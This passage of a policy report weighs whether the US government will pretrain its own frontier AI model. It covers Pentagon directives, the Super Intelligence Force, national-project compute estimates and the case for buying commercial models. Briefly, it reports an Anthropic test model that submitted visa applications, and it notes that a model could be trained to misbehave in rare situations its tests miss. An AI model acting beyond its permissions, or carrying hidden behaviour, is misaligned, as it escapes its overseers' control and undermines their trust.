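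Michael removed most of the doubt that month by naming the replacements. The Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models and would add Google's Gemini next, and he counted xAI's models among the options. Curry also names GPT and Grok. heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* notes that Stanley himself had not mentioned ChatGPT, but it also takes him to mean integrating existing models.

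By September the Pentagon was deploying "military-tuned" versions of commercial models, according to Vincent's report. Someone had adapted companies' models for military use, but that falls well short of pretraining one. Stanley's testimony in May is much better evidence than the March interview of an ambition to train a model, although the interview got more attention.

### The January memo and the June directives

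Hegseth set the Pentagon's AI policy in a memo of 9 January 2026. He issued it with two others, on data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) promises "substantial resources" for computing and lists models among the foundations that the Pentagon must build out, but it contains no instruction to pretrain a model.

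Much of the memo assumes that companies will supply the models. Hegseth tells the chief digital and AI office to get vendors' newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and he makes this a main criterion for future purchases. He also orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, by early July. For computing, he wants to draw on private investment and the platform the Energy Department is building for the Genesis Mission.

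The 30-day rule would make a model built in-house harder to justify. Hegseth writes that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". A first government training run, perhaps a tenth the size of the largest known one, would probably produce a model weaker than commercial models on the day it was finished. Commanders would have little reason to use it except for work that commercial models couldn't do or weren't allowed to do.

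The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells national security agencies to adopt commercial models first and adapt them where necessary. Only where a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations" may agencies customise AI themselves or "develop AI technologies internally". This is the nearest thing to presidential permission for a military or intelligence agency to train its own model, but it does not require any agency to do so, and "AI technologies" could mean small programs, such as one that recognises tanks.

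In response to the Anthropic dispute, Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which a mission depends. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Read strictly, the first rule is hard to meet with a model that runs on its developer's servers, but an agency can meet it by keeping a copy of the weights on a government network and controlling the updates. The memorandum suggests "contractual clauses or other means", so agencies can comply without training their own models.

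Its section on computing could matter more in the long run. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to draw up a plan. If Congress provides the money, the plan should include high-security computing centres for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". A classified annex was due by the same date. Hegseth's January memo also has a classified annex, so the published texts may not be the whole policy.

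The other June directive, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is a 2 June executive order that covers cyber defence and the testing of powerful models. It does not cover the government training or owning a model.

### Who inside the Pentagon would do it

The chief digital and AI office is the obvious sponsor. Stanley runs it and presented the plan for the national centres. In January Hegseth gave it authority to release any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, which would help it assemble a training set. Its weakness is staffing. Michael told DefenseScoop that he had to "rebuild talent" there after senior leaders and technical staff left during the administration's cuts to the federal workforce, and that he was on a "recruiting binge". The office is still refilling ordinary technical posts, so it is badly placed to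 recruit the few people who have managed a very large training run.

Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has more power to remove obstacles. He receives monthly reports on the main AI projects, and his "Barrier Removal Board" can waive rules that aren't fixed in law. If the Pentagon decided to pretrain a model, he would probably be the official who pushed it through, but his staff would need someone else to train it.

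DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has the technical ambition but works mainly by paying companies and universities. It is a partner in Ender's Foundry, one of Hegseth's priority projects, which simulates battles to develop tactics for people and machines fighting together. A DARPA programme could easily finance new training methods. If it financed a large model, a contractor would most likely do the pretraining, so the model would not count as government-trained.

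The High Performance Computing Modernization Program may be the best technical fit, although neither Hegseth's memo nor Stanley's testimony mentions it. It provides supercomputers that military scientists and engineers share, mainly for simulation. Its staff already schedule long jobs on large machines, much as staff at the national laboratories do. To train a frontier model, the program would need far more AI chips and a senior official willing to assign it the job.

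The Army, Navy and Air Force have bases and research laboratories, and they plan to build the power plants that the national centres would stand beside. Hegseth told each service to name an official for AI integration and choose at least three projects modelled on his own. That will produce many uses of AI, so a service is likelier to provide the site for a large training computer than to be the first to use one.

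If the Pentagon were first, Michael would most likely back the programme, Stanley's office would manage it, and company engineers would do most of the work. To count as government training, it would need permanent technical staff like the computing programme's, but many more of them. The Energy Department already has such people at its laboratories, which is the main reason to doubt that the Pentagon will be first.

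### The intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government networks, has the largest public role in AI of any US intelligence agency. Under the order of 2 June, its director decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The memorandum of 5 June gives the agency further work on testing methods and on helping companies protect their models from theft and copying.

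All of this concerns models that companies have trained. It might even weaken the case for an agency to train its own, because an agency that can examine the newest commercial systems before their public release loses less by not having one. But an agency that tests every leading model in secret will learn a good deal about how such models behave and where they fail, which would be useful if it ever trained one.

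The public directives contain less about the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images. The general instructions in the June memorandum apply to both. They require agencies with intelligence branches to speed up their purchases of advanced models from several suppliers, and require intelligence and defence officials to set up exchanges for sharing data and models across secure networks. An agency could use such an exchange to share a model it had trained itself, but there is no public sign that the CIA or NGA plans a large training run.

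### Could a secret run already exist?

A training run that only just met the known threshold would be fairly easy to hide. It would use about 18,000 H100-class chips, which would draw between 14 and 23 megawatts depending on how efficiently the engineers used them. An agency could put that load in an existing secure data centre without neighbours noticing anything new.

Buying the chips wouldn't necessarily reveal the project either. At the cost per chip that Epoch estimates for OpenAI's Abilene site, which includes the building, 18,000 chips would cost about $560 million. That is a lot for a single secret project, but an agency with a classified budget could spread it over several years. It could also rent the capacity from a cloud company that already works on classified networks, and the chip purchase would then look like another order by Amazon or Microsoft.

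Recruitment would be harder to hide, because colleagues would notice if a few dozen experienced engineers left the leading companies for jobs they couldn't discuss. A smaller team using published methods might attract no attention, particularly if it included staff who already had clearances. But that team would have to learn by experiment, which could take far more computing than the final training run.

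A secret government model that matched the best private ones is much less plausible. A government cluster as large as the one OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra would need well over 100 megawatts, billions of dollars' worth of chips from a supplier whose large customers are closely watched, and a large staff with rare skills. The government might hide any one of these for a time, but hiding them all through a year or two of construction would be very difficult.

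Officials have also acted as if the government has no frontier model of its own. They took more than six months to replace Claude with other companies' products, and they kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos while fighting the company in court. This is weak evidence that the NSA and CIA have no such model, because most of the officials looking for a replacement would not know about a sufficiently secret programme. It is stronger evidence that the Pentagon's own AI leaders did not have one, since they had strong reason to use it in 2026.

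## The case for a national project built around private companies

The engineers who have run the largest AI training jobs work at private companies, not at the Energy Department or the Pentagon, and those companies also have most of the chips. The first frontier-scale run under government direction might therefore combine several companies' staff and computers in one federal project.

The model would be government-trained only if the researchers joined the public payroll or a national laboratory and the government took control of the chips. Otherwise the project would be closer to a very large defence contract.

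### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this view in 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His argument has six premises:

1. **AI much smarter than people would decide wars.** Aschenbrenner thinks it could make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he compares it to nuclear weapons rather than the internet.
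2. **Officials will realise this late and then act fast.** In 2020 Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of taking Covid seriously. A model that hacked critical systems by itself could have a similar effect, and so could the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies.
3. **Companies can't keep out a determined Chinese intelligence service.** Doing so would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection of data centres, much of which only government can provide. Aschenbrenner thinks this premise is almost enough by itself.
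4. **Elected government should command such a weapon.** Courts, laws and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".
5. **Competing companies won't slow down for safety.** A company that delays a training run by three months may lose its lead unless its rivals wait too, and regulators would be too slow to make such decisions week by week.
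6. **The United States will need to pool its scientists and chips.** It would have to stay ahead of China and then stop dangerous systems from spreading.

He concludes that some form of government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. He doesn't expect soldiers to take over the companies' offices. The companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would fund the project. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks an earlier start would be better.

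The premises make a good case that government will get heavily involved, but a weaker one that it will run a single merged project. Intelligence agencies could help five companies protect their weights without combining them. Government could also control the military use of a model that a company had trained. The fifth premise is the strongest support for a merger, because several companies would have to slow down together. But a binding agreement among them might achieve the same thing.

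An incident in 2026 partly tested the second premise. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before President Trump's new AI task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force responded by warning companies and planning a reporting system. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that this was not the terrifying demonstration he had in mind. He also expected government to be slow. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full bomb programme did not start until December 1941.

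### A recommendation to Congress, and a warning about security

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission gives Congress non-binding advice. Its top recommendation in November 2024, as quoted by Berg and Ho, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. The Commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority under defence procurement rules, so it too expected companies to do most of the work.

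Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government on AI security, developed Aschenbrenner's third premise in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They argued that the large data centres then being built were vulnerable to theft of model weights and to cheap sabotage that could disable a site for months. Many electrical parts came from China, and replacements were slow to arrive. Developers would have to design in protection before construction, because some sites might be impossible to secure once built.

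This is a strong argument for involving the intelligence agencies before construction starts. It supports a merger less clearly, since companies could build their own sites to federal security standards. A merged project would also give spies and saboteurs a single target containing everything.

### How large could the project be?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power a national project could bring to one training run. They assumed the government would start the project, pool private chips and spend as large a share of the economy as it had on earlier national projects. They were not predicting that the government would do this.

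At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP a year, which would have been about $122 billion in 2025. The Apollo programme reached 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho took the Apollo figure for three years, set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware, and assumed that each dollar would buy 30% more computing every year. The project could then buy as much computing as $779 billion would buy at first-year prices:

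0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ≈ $779 billion

An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second for each dollar of its price, so the money buys a peak of 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second. They assumed a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), 40% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the speed:

1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

As a check, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers. This gave hardware sales of about $230 billion a year, close to the Apollo figure, and a total number of chips equivalent to 27 million H100s. They calculated that these chips could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, although the assumptions in their first calculation would give 1.9 × 10^29. Their headline estimate was 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times as much as Grok-3, then the largest known model.

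A lack of power could have prevented this, since Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. They thought the government could concentrate enough new gas plants in one area, because developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas power in 2027. It could also enlarge a planned site, such as Abilene, and divert electricity from nearby power stations. They estimated that the new plants would cost about $8 billion, a small fraction of the cost of the chips. They acknowledged that a plant of more than 3 gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build.

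Data from 2026 suggest that Berg and Ho underestimated the power the project would need. At the ratio of power to computing in Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 and Abilene, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need 17 to 22 gigawatts, not counting cooling. If new chips became 40% more efficient in a year, as Berg and Ho assumed, the project would still need at least 12 gigawatts. With only 7.4 gigawatts and 2026 efficiency, a 100-day run would reach 6 to 8 × 10^28 FLOP, still more than 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

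Berg and Ho's claim that a national project would bring a two-year acceleration depends on how fast private training runs would grow without one. If the largest run grew fourfold a year, as they assumed, it would reach 500 times the size of Grok-3's in the summer of 2029, about four and a half years after Grok-3. A project that finished in late 2027 would be nearly two years ahead. At the fivefold rate that Epoch reported in 2026, private companies would reach that size around the end of 2028, so the project would gain only about one year.

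### What would consolidation add now?

The estimate assumed three years of spending on the project, but the end of 2027 is a year away and nobody has started. To come close to that date, the government would have to take over computers that companies have already bought or ordered.

It would also add money to an industry that no longer lacks it. Anthropic alone has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that draws on press reports. That averages about $52 billion a year. As a share of GDP, three companies spending that much each year would together exceed the Manhattan Project's peak, and five would exceed Apollo's.

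A project could still concentrate computing power. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the companies' chips would by itself multiply the largest developer's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. The gain is greatest when several companies have about the same amount. If one company owned half the chips, pooling would only double what it had.

The government might gain as much by reassigning chips within a company as by merging companies. If each of the GPUs behind GPT-6 Astra did the work of two and a half H100s, OpenAI's run used about a quarter of its Abilene site. A federal director could therefore give a run about four times as much computing power by stopping the site's other work. But much of that work serves customers, whose payments help to finance the chips, so the government would probably have to compensate OpenAI.

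Researchers also need chips for experiments. A 100-day run on every available chip would use 27% of a year's computing, a larger share than final runs used at any of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. Engineers from rival companies would have to agree on software, data and a design before they could begin. In its first year, a merged project could easily be slower than the companies it replaced.

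### From contracts to seizure

The simplest route is a contract. The Pentagon already has agreements with eight companies and could commission a training run much as it commissions a new aircraft. However, a company can decline a contract, and the agency needs money from Congress to pay for one. A full merger would leave only one supplier, whereas the President's June memorandum favours models "from multiple vendors" (New Kerala, 2026).

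The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the President require companies to accept government orders for national defence and fill them before others. He can also help finance production and approve agreements under which rivals cooperate with some protection from antitrust law. Such agreements are the nearest legal match for Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger. Officials used the Act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. Berg and Ho suggest using it to give a project first claim on power equipment.

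President Biden's 2023 executive order used the information-gathering powers of the Defense Production Act to impose a reporting rule on AI developers. In February 2026 Hegseth proposed using the Act against Anthropic, but the Pentagon blacklisted the company instead.

The Act is much less useful for taking over a company. A supplier can generally refuse an order for something it doesn't normally sell. Anthropic sells Claude, but a version of Claude without its restrictions, or a joint training run with Google, might count as a different product. Berg and Ho also suggest using the Act to requisition power plants, but Congress let the Act's original requisition powers lapse in 1953. An order to a company also can't stop its researchers from resigning.

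In June 2026 Trump said the government might take direct stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Anthropic did not take part. A minority stake gives its owner a share of the profits and perhaps some votes, but no right to direct a training run. When the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed not to take a board seat.

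A President could also claim emergency powers. President Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The main modern law on economic emergencies deals with foreign threats and foreign-owned property, so it is poorly suited to seizing an American company. Another law allows the President to take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind. There is no public record of the government trying to seize an AI company under any of these powers.

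Congress could nationalise the companies, as the journalist Spencer Ackerman urged in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), but the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. Anthropic is reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, so buying it could cost about as much as eight years of spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more regulation but not for nationalisation, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026).

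### Why it might not happen

Private capital already pays for frontier AI. Anthropic alone hopes to raise more than $100 billion from its share sale, according to Common Dreams. AI companies also have millions of paying customers, whereas the government was the only likely buyer for an atomic bomb in 1942. Companies therefore have one less reason to agree to a merger, though this doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's case, which depends more on secrecy and control than on money.

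That could change if the companies' income fell short. About 80% of Anthropic's reported computing commitments can't be cancelled, and a company in that position might welcome a federal partner. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, claims that AI companies already want government involvement to limit their legal liability and steady their finances, according to Il Foglio. Karp is not a neutral observer, since Palantir sells software to the military.

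Companies and their staff might also refuse. Anthropic was willing to go to court over two restrictions on its model, and it would have to concede far more in a merger. The researchers matter even more, because a few hundred of them could stop the project by staying away. Aschenbrenner expects them to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Physicists accepted similar conditions during the Second World War, but they believed Germany was working on a bomb. Without a comparable threat, many AI researchers would probably take other jobs.

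Another critic, Adam Thierer, observes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people have called for political control of every major new technology, usually for reasons of safety or security. Electricity, aircraft and computers still mostly stayed in private hands, even when the military was an early customer.

Aschenbrenner replies that private use can flourish alongside a military project. His example is Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military, then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner. But Boeing stayed a separate company and competed with others for the next contract, so the example better supports paying companies to train models for the government than merging the companies.

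A stronger reply is that frontier training depends on many scarce chips, which a government can count and control much as it controls enriched uranium. Electricity had no such bottleneck. That control would weaken if cheaper methods let many developers train equally capable models. Taking over the five leading companies might then no longer be enough by the time officials were alarmed and ready to act.

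### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. He gave it the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, though its name suggests a national project. It also handles the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. Its members report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

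Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, and the outside participants include David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

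Clayton, Michael and Kupor are the sort of people who would have to approve a national project. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Michael knows what the Pentagon wants, and Kupor could help with hiring. But according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the White House had released by 5 October gave them authority over the companies.

The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027. By then, according to Hindustan Times, the members must report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes that they consider whether the law should require companies to disclose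 security breaches.

At the October meeting, the members asked the President's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. Clayton will help lead a group working on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge that six companies signed in September.

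The administration has since kept to the same approach. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign governments and criminals. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that AI development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

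On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. Officials and companies were still discussing how the companies should supervise models they train separately. CNA's account of the White House statement contains no mention of a joint training run.

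## The case that government will remain a customer

All the frontier models that federal agencies are known to use come from companies. People who expect this to continue think an agency will do better to buy a model and adapt it, because pretraining its own would cost more, take longer and produce a worse model. Their prediction will hold if officials keep doing what they did in 2026, and it doesn't depend on a crisis, merger or new law.

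### A department that no longer leads

The Energy Department was once such an important buyer of large computers that manufacturers designed machines around its needs. In *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*, Glenn Lockwood argued in 2024 that the department had lost that position. Lockwood, who had left one of the department's laboratories and joined Microsoft, was answering the department's request for advice on FASST, the laboratories' earlier plan for AI.

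Lockwood's main evidence is buying power. Nvidia had disclosed that four customers accounted for almost half of its quarterly revenue, and each bought more than the department's supercomputing programmes could afford. Chipmakers therefore design for those customers. He adds that the department did little to bring about the chips AI now depends on. In 2018, its Summit supercomputer became the first flagship machine with Nvidia's special circuits for AI arithmetic, but the launch announcement didn't mention them.

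Lockwood also thinks the department moves too slowly. He compares it with Microsoft, which took less than two years to make an increase in computing power that took the department's Oak Ridge laboratory four. The department asked for bids on Frontier, its first machine to reach a billion billion calculations per second, in 2018, and Frontier entered the world rankings in June 2022. xAI and Nvidia took less than three weeks to get a machine of that class from its first rack to its first job, but that time covers only installation, while Frontier's covers the whole procurement.

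Pretraining would also displace other work. Meta needed 54 days of computing to train Llama 3.1 405B. Lockwood estimates that the same run would have taken Frontier at least three to six months, with no other jobs running. A run that just met today's frontier-scale threshold would be about a third larger and would take Frontier four to eight months. Argonne's planned Solstice system should be much faster.

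In later notes, Lockwood describes government as "ice skating uphill". If a new supercomputer arrives six months late, a scientist runs the simulation six months later, but a company can lose a fortune. He therefore thinks paying customers will always push companies harder than researchers push a laboratory.

His employer sold computing to government, so he had an interest in the conclusion, though he described the opinions as his own. He also doubted that AI companies would see much reason to work with the department, but by October 2026 eleven partners had pledged $2.4 billion in tools and credits to the Genesis Mission. Those pledges, however, mostly make the department a better-supplied customer.

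### The price of staying near the front

A model can lose its lead within months when a competitor releases a better one. An agency that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to keep training new models.

Suppose the government trained one model a year, each with a tenth of the compute of the largest run at the time. The first would cost about $49 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest run grew fivefold a year and each dollar bought 30% more computing each year, as Berg and Ho assumed, the cost would rise about 3.8-fold annually (5 ÷ 1.3). The second run would cost about $190 million and the third about $725 million, for a total of about $960 million. Adding experiments in the proportion that Denain and Wu found at OpenAI would bring the total to nearly $10 billion.

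The total could be much lower. No known training run has exceeded Grok 4's since July 2025, and an agency could save on experiments by copying published methods. The first run is also cheap by the Pentagon's standards. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI and SpaceXAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Either contract, at its full value, would pay for four such runs. Buying looks better mainly because the supplier pays for the experiments and the next model, and spreads the cost over millions of other customers.

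The argument assumes that an agency needs a model close to the best. Hegseth's instruction to give users new commercial models within 30 days suggests the Pentagon does. But a laboratory that wants to repeat an experiment five years later might prefer an older model it can keep unchanged.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon is a customer of AI companies for its largest AI service, GenAI.mil, a secure website where its staff can use commercial chatbots. The site opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini.

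On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its enterprise generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. An official told her that the Pentagon wanted to prevent "vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier it can't easily replace. Claude was also due to join the portal until the dispute with Anthropic.

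The Department of War recommends ChatGPT Mil for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's military business told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is of this kind. A clerk filling in a travel form does not need a model trained on intercepted signals. OpenAI does not train its models on what staff type into ChatGPT Mil.

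GenAI.mil's user numbers are impressive but hard to compare. The service passed a million unique users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June Emil Michael claimed 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December. He was probably counting everyone who had ever tried the service, since the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) counted 1.6 million users in total over the first six months.

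The December baseline is doubtful too. NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force Research Laboratory had run since June 2024, had alone attracted 700,000 users, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Much of GenAI.mil's growth may therefore have come from people who already used AI at work.

*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that GenAI.mil had reached 1.7 million total users by early July, with more than 100,000 custom AI agents. The total was still about 1.7 million at the end of August, out of a workforce of more than 3 million. More than 2 million people then used the service in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published on 24 September. ChatGPT's arrival may explain some of the increase. None of these figures measures how much time the tools save or how often their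 answers are wrong.

The Pentagon's decisions about its own tools are stronger evidence that government will remain a customer. It shut down NIPRGPT in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, even though NIPRGPT had 700,000 users. The CDAO is also retiring GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and moving its data into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. Neither tool was a frontier model, but both worked and had government sponsors, and officials still preferred to buy.

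### Training on classified data

Even the Pentagon's plan to train on secret material gives companies a central role. Until 2026, analysts could use the language models on its classified networks to process secret documents, for example to summarise a surveillance report, but the models were not trained on those documents.

Officials now want companies such as OpenAI and xAI to train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The companies would supply copies of their models for training in data centres accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would first measure how well the models do with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

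The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. If government engineers ran the fine-tuning, they would gain some of the experience an agency would need for a larger training run.

It is less clear who would own the resulting model. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* says a federal purchasing rule proposed by the General Services Administration could give government broad ownership of modifications and customisations, without corresponding rights for the supplier. The rule would apply only if the agency finalised it and a contract included it. Even then, government might own the changes to a model but not the original. Engineers can store the changes from fine-tuning as a small separate set of weights, which is useless without the company's much larger set.

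Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, warned that a shared model could leak secrets between users with different clearances, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. If a model only reads documents, ordinary software can check the user's clearance before giving the model each file. Training on the files spreads their content across the model's weights, and no one can reliably block parts of it for particular users. The government could afford to fine-tune a separate copy for each group of users, but pretraining a separate model for each group would be far too expensive.

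### When a smaller model is enough

Some military and scientific jobs need a model that companies don't sell, but that model may not have to be large. Lockwood accuses Energy Department experts of blurring the distinction between specialized models and large ones. In their presentations, he writes, they call for scientific models with trillions of weights, then cite the successes of models with a few billion, which a laboratory can train in a couple of hours.

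He advises the department to leave the huge models to industry and train small ones on its own scientific data. The department could use a company's model to generate training examples for the small ones, a method called distillation. The laboratories would then own the small models but would still depend on a company for the large one.

A small model works best when its data is unlike ordinary text. A network that predicts the result of a physics simulation doesn't need to be trained on novels or code. For language tasks, Lockwood thinks a larger general model will beat a smaller one fine-tuned for the subject. He bases this on scaling laws, the measured relation between a language model's size and its performance, which he says have held consistently.

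Several start-ups disagree, at least about war. One of them, Smack Technologies, has raised $32 million and trains models on combat data and the experience of former operators, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. Its co-founder Andrew Markoff says "there is no training set for World War Three". He claims that commercial language models can't schedule an operation in which aircraft, sensors and weapons from around the world must act seconds apart. Markoff sells a competing product, and general models are improving quickly, so a buyer should test both on the same problem.

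The start-ups have a stronger case where users can't connect to a data centre. A drone whose radio link is jammed can use only a model small enough to run on board. Sherman Williams, who invests in these companies, argues that a model 85% as capable is worth more there than a better one users can't reach. He also notes that Iran targeted an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, so a remote model can fail even when the local network works.

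None of this requires a frontier-scale run. Smack's entire $32 million would cover only about two-thirds of the smallest such run, even if none of it went to staff or experiments. Williams describes the start-ups as adapting open models for classified use and says they "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". The Army's Project Aria, which will develop models and tools for soldiers' practical problems, might also produce some small models.

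### What a customer can't control

The case that government will remain a customer is weakest on control. The military learned in 2026 that a supplier can refuse a use the supplier considers wrong. According to Defense One, Michael said he also worried that Anthropic might cut off access around the time of an operation, when the Pentagon had no other supplier.

Hiring more suppliers helps the government only if they don't all object to the same uses. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines" for classified work and claims that several other developers generally share them. One of these, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, was also one of Anthropic's two restrictions. By September, OpenAI and Google were allowing "any lawful government purpose", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. A company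 that accepts such terms can still limit how its models are used. When OpenAI announced its classified agreement, its national security lead explained that the models would run only in the cloud, which kept them out of weapons and sensors.

Models can also refuse requests that their developers' contracts allow, because developers train them to turn down anything that looks dangerous. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". The request shows that a large customer can bargain over a model's behaviour, but has to ask the developer to change it.

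Inspection is a harder problem because an agency can test a company's model but usually can't see all the data or training methods that shaped it. If somebody trained the model to behave badly in a rare situation, the agency's tests might never produce that situation. An agency that did its own pretraining would know what went into the model, even if it couldn't explain every answer.

Companies may also neglect work that too few customers will pay for. Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer who now works for the AI company webAI, says defence buyers want "control over the model, the data, and the infrastructure it runs on". A company that serves hundreds of millions of people has little reason to redesign its product for a submarine or a nuclear weapons laboratory. But the government can pay for the redesign, as it does with aircraft, so it doesn't need to pretrain its own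 model for this reason alone.

### Public AI, or a public copy

Some critics of this dependence want government to become a developer. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal worry that a handful of lightly regulated companies could overcharge government, put their own interests first or fail when it needs them. They propose computing infrastructure and models that the public sector would fund, own and run with its own technical staff. They would also regulate the private companies more like public utilities.

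The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a democratic case, rather than a defence case, for publicly built models that anyone can use. They want public oversight of decisions such as what data goes into training. These models would compete with corporate AI but not replace it, much as public libraries exist alongside bookshops.

Either plan could lead to a government-trained model, and the economic argument is weaker against them than against a bid for leadership. A public model could be useful without being the best if people could trust and rely on it, so it might not need to be frontier-scale. Lockwood thinks Schneier's idea is good in principle but unworkable in practice.

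An agency could gain independence more cheaply by downloading open weights, or licensing a company's closed ones, and running them on its own computers. The developer couldn't switch off or secretly change the agency's copy, and government engineers could fine-tune it to refuse less or to learn a specialised task.

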